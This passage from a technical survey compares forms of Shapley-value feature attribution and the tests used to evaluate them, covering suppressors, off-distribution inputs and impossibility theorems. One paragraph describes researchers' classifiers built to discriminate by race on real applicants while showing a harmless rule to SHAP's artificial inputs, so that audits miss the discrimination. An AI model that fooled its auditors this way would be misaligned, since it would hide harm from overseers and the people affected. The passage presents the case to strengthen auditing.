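The score of ¼ for x₂ is reasonable if the question is about information. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) holds that the conditional form suits questions about which features carry information about the prediction, rather than what happens when we intervene on them. One reason to ask which features carry information is to find proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) cites the example of redlining, in which lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A marginal score of zero for race would describe such a lender's model correctly but would not reveal that the model was using neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

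Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using the age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement of people in an American health survey. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it among the features to score, it received conditional credit and the other features received less. They suggest this approach could expose a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although they acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

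However, conditional scores can't distinguish the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ in the equal-features example, because the two models return the same output for every case that ever occurs. If x₁ is income and x₂ is race, both coded as 0 or 1, a regulator couldn't tell from these scores which of them the bank's model uses. Marginal scores would distinguish the two models, but they would give race a score of 0 in the income model, even though that model's decisions divide applicants exactly by race. A regulator enforcing a ban on race as an input needs the marginal scores, while one investigating unequal outcomes needs to know about the association between race and income.

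Chen and colleagues describe a choice between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data", and test each with an application. To test the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default (the scale on which this kind of model adds up its features) fell much further with the marginal ranking.

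This experiment favours marginal scores by construction, because setting a feature to its mean in a model of this kind changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal score. It also assumes that applicants can change one feature and leave the rest alone, which the applicant who changed jobs could not do. The experiment confirms that marginal scores describe the bank's model, but it doesn't show that they would help anyone get a loan.

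The second application is a search for genes that affect how patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response by summing the measurements for 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model with a penalty that drives many coefficients to zero. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso model tends to keep one and drop the others, and marginal scores are zero for the dropped genes. Conditional scores spread credit across the correlated genes, and ranking by them recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal scores.

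Elastic Net, another linear model, achieved a similar result without conditional scores. It spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, so its marginal scores also recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso model's did. Training it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours. A researcher who cares about the genes rather than a particular model may therefore find it easier to choose a more suitable model than a more complicated score.

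### The case against both

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. The marginal rule runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, where the model's behaviour may have nothing to do with what it learned. The conditional rule avoids this but requires estimating how the unknown features are distributed given each possible set of known features, and with d features there are 2^d such sets. The explanation depends on those estimates as well as on the model. It can also be hard to tell how precise the scores are. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that two packages for estimating conditional importance do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees, and it derives such intervals for importance across a population.

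Conditional scores also depend on which features we include. Take the product f(a, b) = a × b again, but let a and b be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is ¼, so the scores must add up to ¾, and by symmetry each feature gets ⅜. Now add a feature c that always equals b. The model's outputs don't change, but the conditional score of a rises to 5/12, while b and c get 1/6 each. Together b and c get ⅓, less than the ⅜ b had on its own. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. They point out that if b were a sensitive feature and c were not, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures depending on whether they included c.

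Another of their objections applies even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. If a model multiplies features that each average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, whatever its value in the input. For example, if the model is a × b and the input is (10, 0.1), both features get ½.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each form is meaningful in the right application. The two positions overlap, since Kumar and colleagues also accept that the values have a clear interpretation in some narrow settings. For example, a feature that the model ignores always gets a marginal score of 0, however strangely the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. This helps the regulator enforcing a ban on race as an input, because any nonzero score proves that the model depends on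 race, though perhaps only for combinations of features that no applicant has.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree with Janzing and colleagues that a score should measure the effect of an intervention, but they intervene on the features in the world instead of on the model's inputs. Their value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big],$$

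where the unknown features respond to the intervention as they would in reality. For the applicant whose savings depend on her income, a causal Shapley value includes both the direct effect of income on the output and its indirect effect through savings. Marginal scores include only direct effects.

In the equal-features example, the causal scores depend on why the features are equal. If x₂ causes x₁, then setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each feature gets ¼. If x₁ causes x₂, or if a hidden factor causes both, then setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and the scores are ½ and 0. The model and the data are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which scores are correct.

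Heskes and colleagues make this point with four causal structures that produce the same data. Neither marginal nor conditional scores change from one structure to another, because both depend only on the model and on how the features are distributed. To calculate causal scores, a researcher needs further knowledge, ideally a complete causal model, but Heskes and colleagues show how to calculate them with less. The researcher groups the features, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether any remaining correlation within each group comes from a hidden common cause or from features that affect one another. With obesity and sleep apnoea, for example, it matters whether a genetic predisposition leads to both or each makes the other worse.

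They applied the method to a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., assuming that season affects the weather and not the reverse. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals on both days. Marginal scores were nearly the same for the two predictions and attributed them mostly to temperature. Causal scores divided the credit between season and temperature, so they differed between the two days.

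Frye and colleagues had earlier proposed another way to use causal knowledge, called asymmetric Shapley values. These keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies this idea to genetic data. For the two days in Washington, season got most of the credit under asymmetric scores because it is the root cause. Heskes and colleagues consider this reasonable where events follow a clear order in time, but show that the scores are sensitive to mistakes about that order. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the output is 1, both features get ¼. If the researcher declares that the first feature comes before the second, the scores become 0 and ½, even though neither feature affects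 the other.

Heskes and colleagues argue from psychological theories that causal scores match human intuition, but they leave testing this with users to later studies. The need for causal knowledge may be a bigger obstacle. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) avoids this need by giving a joint score to features that depend on one another. In the equal-features example, x₁ and x₂ would get a joint score of ½. This removes the arbitrary split, but the regulator would still not know which of the two features the model uses.

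### Features that help without being informative

*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) studies features called suppressors. Unlike the credited features discussed so far, a suppressor has no association with the target (the outcome the model is trained to predict), but it helps the model remove noise from another feature. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can still predict the disease better by using age to adjust the reading.

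This example is a variant of one of theirs. Let the target z and a disturbance d be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The model receives x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, and it returns x₁ − x₂, which is exactly z. Alone, x₁ accounts for half of the variance in z and x₂ accounts for none, but together they account for all of it.

Suppose z = 1 and d = 2, so the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. The average output is 0. Each marginal score is the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which gives 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂.

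The conditional scores depend on how learning each feature changes the output we expect. If we first learn that x₁ is 3, we expect an output of 1.5, because z and d vary equally and we expect each to account for half of the total. Learning that x₂ is 2 then lowers the expected output to 1. If we learn x₂ first, the expected output stays at 0, and learning x₁ then raises it to 1. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives 1.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂.

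If x₂ causes x₁, as age affects blood pressure, we can also calculate causal scores. Setting x₁ to 3 leaves x₂ at its average of 0, so the expected output is 3. Setting x₂ to 2 raises x₁ by the same amount, so the expected output stays at 0. The scores are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

| Type of Shapley value | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | −0.25 |
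| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 2 | −1 |
| Asymmetric, with x₂ before x₁ | 1 | 0 |

Only the asymmetric values give x₂ a score of 0. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its own suppressor example. Most of the causal variants it examined either gave no credit to the informative feature or gave some to the suppressor. The exception, a modified form of asymmetric Shapley values, behaved inconsistently, depending on whether the features caused the target or the target caused the features. The paper also links the problem to collider bias, a false association that appears when we take account of a common effect of two independent causes. Here x₁ is the common effect of z and d. Once we know that x₁ is 3, a larger d implies a smaller z, which produces the conditional score of −0.25.

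Haufe and colleagues collect proofs that many popular methods, including gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both marginal and conditional SHAP, give credit to suppressors. They note that the result for Shapley values may depend on the value function. Common tests of faithfulness, which remove a highly scored feature and check whether the model performs worse, don't detect the problem. Removing x₂ makes this model worse, so a method that gives x₂ a large score passes.

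Some methods correctly ignore suppressors in simple examples, but Haufe and colleagues report that these either don't apply to nonlinear models or perform poorly on nonlinear data. Choosing a simpler model doesn't help, since even the best possible linear model in their examples gives the suppressor a nonzero coefficient. They trace the failures to methods that specify a calculation without defining the problem it should solve.

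Whether a score of −2 for x₂ is wrong depends on what the user wants to know. Haufe and colleagues doubt that we can learn anything useful about the model by changing x₂ alone, because this creates inputs that could not occur in the data. But such inputs do occur when equipment fails. If the sensor for x₂ breaks and reports its average of 0, the model will return 3 instead of 1. The marginal score is therefore right for a developer who wants to know how much the model relies on that sensor.

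The same score would mislead a doctor who uses it to check a diagnosis. If age gets a large negative score, she may conclude that the model treats old age as a sign of health, or she may reject a good model because she knows that age has nothing to do with the disease. A scientist looking for causes of the disease might waste time on age. The score is also a poor guide to what happens when someone changes x₂ in the world. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₁ changes by the same amount, and neither the model's output nor the target changes.

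Haufe and colleagues extend the warning to fairness. A high score for a protected attribute may mean only that the model uses it to correct another feature, as it might correct a blood pressure reading for age. They conclude that such a score doesn't necessarily show that the model "uses" the attribute. That conclusion goes too far if the law forbids the attribute as an input, because a correction is still a use. But they are right to warn against taking the score as evidence that the model penalises a group.

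### Is the dispute about causation?

As in the postcode example, much of this dispute arises because people don't specify whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the system that produced the data. Once they do, Janzing and colleagues no longer contradict the defenders of conditional scores, and neither side is mistaken about causation. In the equal-features example, x₂ has no effect on the model's output and also predicts it perfectly.

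People who don't say whether an attribution should describe only the model or also the world may still have one of these in mind. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value, and the one they rated clearest treats every unknown feature as independent of the others. The paper suggests that an account of the model alone may be easier to follow. But a clear explanation can still answer a different question from the reader's, and this variant relies even more on unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal scores do.

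An attribution meant to describe the world could tell us either what a feature reveals about an outcome or what would happen to the outcome if the feature changed. Conditional scores address only the first question, and they do so for the model's prediction rather than the outcome itself. They worked well in the leukaemia experiment partly because Chen and colleagues had built the drug response from the genes, so informative genes were either causes or closely correlated with causes. In the suppressor example, conditional scores give credit to a feature that neither causes the target nor predicts it.

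Causal Shapley values come closer to the second question, but they measure effects on the model's prediction, not on the outcome. In the suppressor example, the values are 2 and −1, although changing x₁ or x₂ would not change z. To learn about effects on the outcome, a researcher also needs evidence that the model would still predict well after the intervention.

There is therefore a causal problem, but it concerns the world rather than the model. Different causal structures can produce the same data, so no choice of value function can show how the features affect one another.

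## Do scores computed from unrealistic inputs mean what people expect?

Marginal Shapley values describe how a model responds to changes in its inputs, but some of the changed inputs could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the features are the length, width and area of a room, computing the scores means running the model on inputs such as a room that measures 4 metres by 5 metres and has an area of 60 square metres. The model learned nothing about such rooms, but its outputs for them still affect the scores.

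Most methods that remove features have this problem, because a model usually needs a value in every position. Researchers therefore black out or blur part of an image, delete words from a text or replace them with a placeholder, and fill a gap in a table with an average or a value from another row. The result is often an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data.

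Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how unrealistic inputs can distort scores. Their classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan away from the tumour, the classifier returned "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A removal score would therefore count those parts as evidence for a tumour. Blacking out patches shifted predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset.

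### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers also use altered inputs to test explanations. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, study two common tests for text classifiers. Let p be the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted, and let E be the set of words that an explanation selects as important. Then

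$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(x\text{ with only }E\text{ kept}),$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\text{ with }E\text{ removed}).$$

Low sufficiency is good because it means the selected words nearly preserve the prediction on their own, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depends on them. Hase and colleagues average sufficiency over explanations that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and comprehensiveness over explanations that remove the same shares. At the 5% setting for sufficiency, the model receives a text with 95% of its words missing.

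Both results depend on what replaces the missing words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06. For the same model and explanation, replacing the other words with words from other texts, which gives "gorgeous a seductive an", lowers the probability to 0.61, so sufficiency is 0.17.

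### What the model learned and what it did not

Sara Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that when a model does worse on altered inputs, we can't tell whether it lost information or was thrown off by unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such doubt about a single trained model. If the output changes when only certain features are replaced, the replacement caused the change. A model that found the altered input familiar would have had different training data, so it would have been a different model. The causal claim behind a removal score is therefore true however strange the input is.

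Their own objection is that people take the score to mean something it doesn't, which Jacovi and Goldberg call social misalignment. They argue that people expect a score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against a decision. But the training data do little to determine the model's output on an input unlike any it was trained on. That output depends largely on the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples, and on the model prior, the tendencies that come from its design and settings. A score computed from such an output also reflects these influences, which people don't expect.

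Their example uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then scores each word by replacing it with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every input is one word long, so every score compares BERT's output for a word with the same baseline, its output for the mask token alone. The mask token appeared in BERT's earlier general training, when the model learned to fill in hidden words, but it has no sentiment label in the dictionary.

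Suppose two training runs produce models with identical outputs for every word in the dictionary, including 0.95 for "superb", but the first model returns 0.5 for the mask token and the second returns 0.9. The score of "superb" is then 0.45 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. Both scores correctly measure the effect of the replacement, but the difference between them has nothing to do with what either model learned about "superb". Sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same problem, so a test could favour an explanation because of how the model treats fragments.

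The argument has two weak points. First, Hase and colleagues reason about what people expect rather than asking them, and they allow that different groups may read scores differently. Second, the random seed also affects what a model does with ordinary inputs. In the postcode example, the seed could determine whether the bank's model relied on income or on postcode, and a rejected applicant would want her explanation to reflect that. Dependence on the seed is therefore a fault only when it comes from outputs that have no bearing on real cases. The sentiment classifier's outputs on text containing mask tokens are a clear example, because no user would submit such text.

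### Training on altered inputs

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on altered inputs, so that the inputs used to compute explanations resemble its training data. Their method, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every text to each training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Using real explanations to choose the words would take too much computation, since a single explanation can require hundreds or thousands of runs of the model.

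They tested this on six text-classification datasets, training ten BERT models on each dataset in the ordinary way and ten with the extra copies. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average and by about 1.5 points at most, and on one dataset it didn't fall. On texts with random words removed, the models trained with the extra copies were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the ordinary ones.

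The new training also changed the results of the explanation tests. For each explanation, Hase and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random selections of words and kept the best. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the best selections had a sufficiency of −1.5 points for ordinary models and 15.4 for the new ones. The negative figure means that ordinary models were slightly more confident with a few words than with the whole text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 for ordinary models to 31.6 for the new ones.

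Both changes are for the worse, but Hase and colleagues argue that the better figures for ordinary models are misleading, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some selection of words that pushes the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. The training can also change which method scores better. On SNLI, a method called Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0), but worse sufficiency for the new models (31.0 against 27.1).

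These experiments show that the tests depend heavily on whether a model was trained on incomplete texts. They don't directly measure how much the random seed affects a particular word's score, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their training may not remove all of the seed's influence. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) provides more direct evidence that ordinary training does little to determine a model's outputs on altered inputs. When mask tokens replaced every word, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class. A model that had learned anything about such inputs would at least have matched that rule. Fine-tuning on partly masked texts fixed this without reducing performance on complete texts, although it took about twice as long and was unstable on two tasks.

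### Newer language models

The results from 2021 concern models like BERT, which have a mask token. Most current language models generate text from left to right and were trained without one, and researchers have not agreed on a substitute. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with the token that marks the end of a text. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses blank spaces, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words with padding tokens and blurs parts of images. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies sufficiency and comprehensiveness to six models but notes that deleting tokens can take the input off distribution.

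Basu and Chakraborty measured how much it matters whether tokens are deleted or replaced, using seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They did the same with 50 random selections of tokens and recorded the explanation's "win rate", the share of those selections that it beat.

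Comparing explanations with random selections matters because removing almost anything damages the input. In a separate set of 120 tests on the reasoning steps of larger models, the raw metrics and the win rates led to different conclusions about comprehensiveness in 44% of cases. In nearly all of these, the raw metric was favourable and the win rate was not. One explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but beat only 20% of random selections.

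For explanations based on attention (the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens), switching between deleting and replacing tokens moved the win rate across the threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on a version of SNLI, where the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. Gradient-based explanations scored between 83% and 84% with either method. Attention would therefore have looked slightly better than gradients with deletion but much worse with replacement. Most gaps were much smaller, and for Qwen 2.5 on the same task the two win rates were almost equal.

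Hase and colleagues advised using the mask token or blocking attention to the removed words in ordinary BERT models, but this advice doesn't fully apply to GPT-2, an early left-to-right model. When Basu and Chakraborty put placeholder tokens into texts for GPT-2, attention's win rate fell from 60% to 13%. They recommend testing with at least two kinds of replacement and treating agreement as strong evidence. Agreement shows that a verdict doesn't depend on one kind of strange input. But "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive", so both tests could still fail to show how the model treats ordinary sentences.

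Other researchers have tried to make the alterations gentler with "soft" versions of the two metrics, which keep each word with a probability equal to its score instead of keeping a fixed number of top-ranked words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours methods with high average scores. A method whose scores average 0.9 keeps about 90% of the words, compared with about 30% for a method averaging 0.3, so it may look more sufficient only because more of the text remains. Huang and Chan correct this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

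The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the altered texts are still unfamiliar to the model. The soft metrics remove a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero. Hase and colleagues had found that this could lower the accuracy of ordinary BERT models by about 10 points more than replacing the same words with the mask token.

### Whose behaviour does the score describe?

Training on altered inputs produces a new model, which is a problem if the aim is to explain the old one. Suppose again that income and postcode each predict repayment perfectly and that the bank's model relies on income alone. If the bank retrains the model on applications with random gaps, it will learn to use postcode whenever income is missing. Removing income then no longer changes the output, and Shapley values that treat a gap as an unknown feature give income and postcode equal scores. Those scores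 correctly describe the new model, but the applicant was rejected by the old model, which ignored her postcode.

A model that has learned to predict well from incomplete inputs returns its best estimate given the features that remain. If its outputs for complete inputs are accurate probabilities, this estimate equals the average of those outputs over all cases that share the known features, which is the conditional value function. Training on incomplete inputs therefore changes what the scores measure, from how the model responds when a feature is replaced to what can be predicted from the remaining features.

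Basu and Chakraborty make a similar point about *F-Fidelity* (2024), which fine-tunes a model to reduce the off-distribution problem before testing explanations of it. They argue that this shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the model in use. An auditor may also want to leave the model unchanged because strange inputs do occur. Applicants leave boxes blank, sensors fail, and attackers look for inputs that a model handles badly. The output on a blank box matters to the applicant who left it blank, even if it depends only on the random seed. This supports testing the kinds of alteration that occur in use, but not mask tokens that no customer can submit.

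Auditors often can't retrain a model because they can reach it only through a company's interface. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that the prediction for an altered input matches the prediction for the complete one. In tests on medical images, questions and tables, this often brought the share of predictions in each class closer to its original level than retraining did. This measure of success is limited, because the share of "healthy" predictions could be right even if the wrong scans received them. Attribution scores computed this way also describe the model together with its correction, so they could hide a fault that users of the uncorrected model would encounter.

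Another way to avoid the conflict is to train a model on incomplete inputs from the start and deploy that same model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that learned by reconstructing texts with hidden words. Its training therefore included mask tokens, and the scores describe the same model that people use. Under their definition of faithfulness, an attribution must predict the effects of interventions, and the training must have covered the altered inputs that those interventions create. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developer's own figures, and the approach can't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

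### Retraining after removal and realistic inputs

Hooker and colleagues responded to their own objection by proposing ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of attribution methods. A researcher removes the highest-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on the modified data, and measures how far accuracy falls. The new model has seen such inputs in training, so any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. But Hase and colleagues note that ROAR can judge only large sets of explanations together, not the explanation of a single decision.

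ROAR can also give a correct explanation a low score. Suppose the bank's model uses only income, and an attribution method ranks income first. The researcher removes income and retrains, and the new model is just as accurate because it uses postcode instead. Income then appears not to matter. The result correctly shows that a lender could do without income data, but it is misleading as a test of whether the explanation was faithful to the bank's model.

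The other remedy is to keep the original model and restrict the altered inputs to realistic ones. Conditional Shapley values do this, so a 4-by-5-metre room always has an area of 20 square metres.

| Approach | Model that produces the outputs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the inputs of the deployed model | The deployed model | What does this model return when we replace the feature in this way? |
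| Training on inputs with gaps | A new model | What does the new model return when it doesn't know the feature? |
| ROAR | A new model for each set of removed features | How well can a model predict the outcome without the features that the method ranked highest? |
| Restricting altered inputs to realistic ones | The deployed model | What does this model return, on average, for real cases that share the known features? |

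Scores computed from realistic inputs also depend on someone's estimate of which inputs are realistic. Hase and colleagues tried this approach for text, using BERT to fill each gap with likely words and averaging the classifier's predictions over the results. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best replacement method, which suggests that plausible words can mislead a classifier more than an obvious gap does. However, the comparison was uneven, because for the other methods they removed ten different random sets of words from each text and took the majority prediction, while for this one they had the resources to test only one set.

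Restricting inputs to realistic ones clearly helps when someone has designed a model to deceive. Kumar and colleagues explain how the deceptive classifiers that Slack and colleagues built exploit unrealistic inputs. Such a model can discriminate by race among real applicants but apply a harmless rule to the artificial ones that SHAP generates. The scores then correctly summarise its behaviour on the artificial applicants but don't show how it treats real ones. Realistic inputs would trigger the discriminatory rule, though the regulator would still have to separate the effect of race from the effects of features correlated with it.

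## Can attribution scores tell a user how the output would change?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a feature's attribution score to infer how changing that feature would change the output can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values. Suppose a bank applicant's income scores −10, and she wants to know whether a higher income would raise her output. She can't safely infer from the negative score that it would, even if the bank avoids unrealistic inputs and computes its scores correctly.

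### Four models with one feature

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. There is nothing to divide among features, so every complete method gives the same score, f(1) − f(0). Now compare four models:

- Model A returns x.
- Model B climbs in a straight line from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at x = 1.
- Model C climbs from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls through 0 at x = 1.
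- Model D always returns 0.

| Model | Score | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B both score 1, but slightly increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. If the feature were income, a user couldn't tell from the score whether a small raise would increase or decrease the output. C and D both score 0, but D ignores the feature, while C responds to it twice as strongly as A does. A developer who took a score of 0 as proof that the model ignores the feature would therefore be wrong about C.

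This can also happen with smooth models. For the function 3x − 2x², x again gets a score of 1, but the output falls from 1 to 0.88 when x rises from 1 to 1.1. A complete score measures the total change in output between the baseline and the input, while the user wants to know how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

### The theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis. She has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input, such as "Would the output rise if this feature increased a little?" The scores are her only information about the model, and she can use any rule to turn them into an answer, including one that involves randomness.

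Two numbers measure how well her rule works. Its sensitivity is the probability that she says "yes" when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that she says "no" when the true answer is no. Both are worst-case figures, so each refers to the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores can do better:

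$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1 .$$

The theorem holds only if the user cannot rule out models that behave one way near the input and another way further away. Bilodeau and colleagues call such a class of models "moderately rich" and note that neural networks easily qualify. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, because otherwise the score would measure the change the user is interested in.

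Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also give 0 to any feature a model ignores. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, these two rules make each feature's score depend only on its own function. Completeness then makes the score equal to that function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. If the baseline is a distribution, the score is the function's value at the input minus its average over that distribution.

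The proof uses this to build pairs of models like A and B. The first model can have any behaviour near the input for which the true answer is yes, and the second any behaviour for which it is no. Each function is then adjusted elsewhere until its difference from the baseline equals the same chosen score. Because the two models have identical scores, the user answers "yes" with the same probability p for both, whatever her rule is. Her rule's sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

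The gradient is not complete, so this theorem does not apply to it. It is 1 for A and −2 for B, and it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but that change may have to be very small. Consider f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), which stays within 0.001 of a straight line. Its gradient varies between −9 and 11 depending on x, while its complete score at x = 1 is within 0.001 of 1. For this model, the complete score better predicts the effect of a change of 0.1, but the gradient is better for a change of a millionth. Which method works better depends on the size of the change and the shape of the model, and we can't learn the shape from either kind of score.

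### Trained models and a cancer study

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the inference fails in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained models, using ROC curves. To draw one, a researcher picks a threshold, such as answering "yes" whenever the score exceeds 0.3, and then varies it, plotting the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged. Guessing produces a diagonal line, where a threshold that catches 70% of the true cases also wrongly flags 70% of the others. Complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing, which suggests that the inference also fails on models that were not designed to make it fail. The paper does not report the area under the curves or a similar summary figure, so it is hard to say how large the shortfall was on each dataset.

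Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study that used Shapley values to judge eligibility rules for clinical trials. The researchers used the health records of 61,094 patients with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed trials. They concluded that many common reasons for excluding patients had little effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death under a treatment with the risk under the alternative. Here the features are the rules, each switched on or off, and the output is the hazard ratio.

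Dropping a rule can change the hazard ratio even when the rule's Shapley value is near zero, because the rule may raise the ratio in some combinations and lower it in others, and these effects can average out to zero.

The study's main recommendation is better supported than its claims about single rules. When the researchers relaxed the rules together, the pool of eligible patients more than doubled on average and the hazard ratio for survival fell by 0.05. That drop is the effect of a particular change to the rules, so it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the scores.

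### Is the theorem too pessimistic?

Linear models are an exception. If an income of 40 (in thousands) scores −10 against a baseline of 60, and the model is linear, each extra thousand adds 0.5 to the output. The applicant can work out that earning 10 thousand more would raise the output by 5. But she has to know that the model is linear, because the same calculation will give a wrong answer if it isn't.

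Weaker restrictions help less. Suppose the bank guarantees that its model is monotonic in income, meaning that the output never changes direction as income rises. This rules out model B, and the applicant could then learn from a nonzero score either that a higher income can't hurt her or that it can't help her, but not how much she would gain. For example, if the output rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, the model is monotonic and the score at x = 2 is 1, but a further increase in income changes nothing. And if the bank says that a higher income never hurts anyone, the applicant knows the direction without the score.

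The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use. But using them wouldn't change the scores of the four models above, because the conditional and marginal rules agree when there is only one feature.

A different reply is that completeness was designed to divide up the difference between an output and a baseline, not to predict changes. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings*, which applies attribution methods to optimisation problems, describes the benefit of completeness as showing how large each feature's contribution is relative to the change from the baseline output. A customer who asks why her insurance premium is 300 euros above the average wants that amount divided up, and a complete method does this. On this view, the feature should score 1 in both model A and model B, since it accounts for the whole difference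 between the two outputs in each.

This reply is correct, but it concedes the point that matters to the rejected applicant, who can change her income from its current level but can't change the bank's baseline. It also gives developers no reason to use a score of 0 as a test for spurious features, one of the uses that Bilodeau and colleagues examine. Methods designed to give useful advice face another difficulty, because scores that always guide recourse can't always stay stable when the input changes slightly.

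### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a small increase in the feature raises the output, a user can run the model with the feature at 1 and at 1.1. These two evaluations distinguish model A from model B, and model C from model D.

The number of combinations to test rises quickly as a question involves more features. Trying two values for each feature gives 1,024 combinations for ten features and over a billion for thirty. An exhaustive search is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels.

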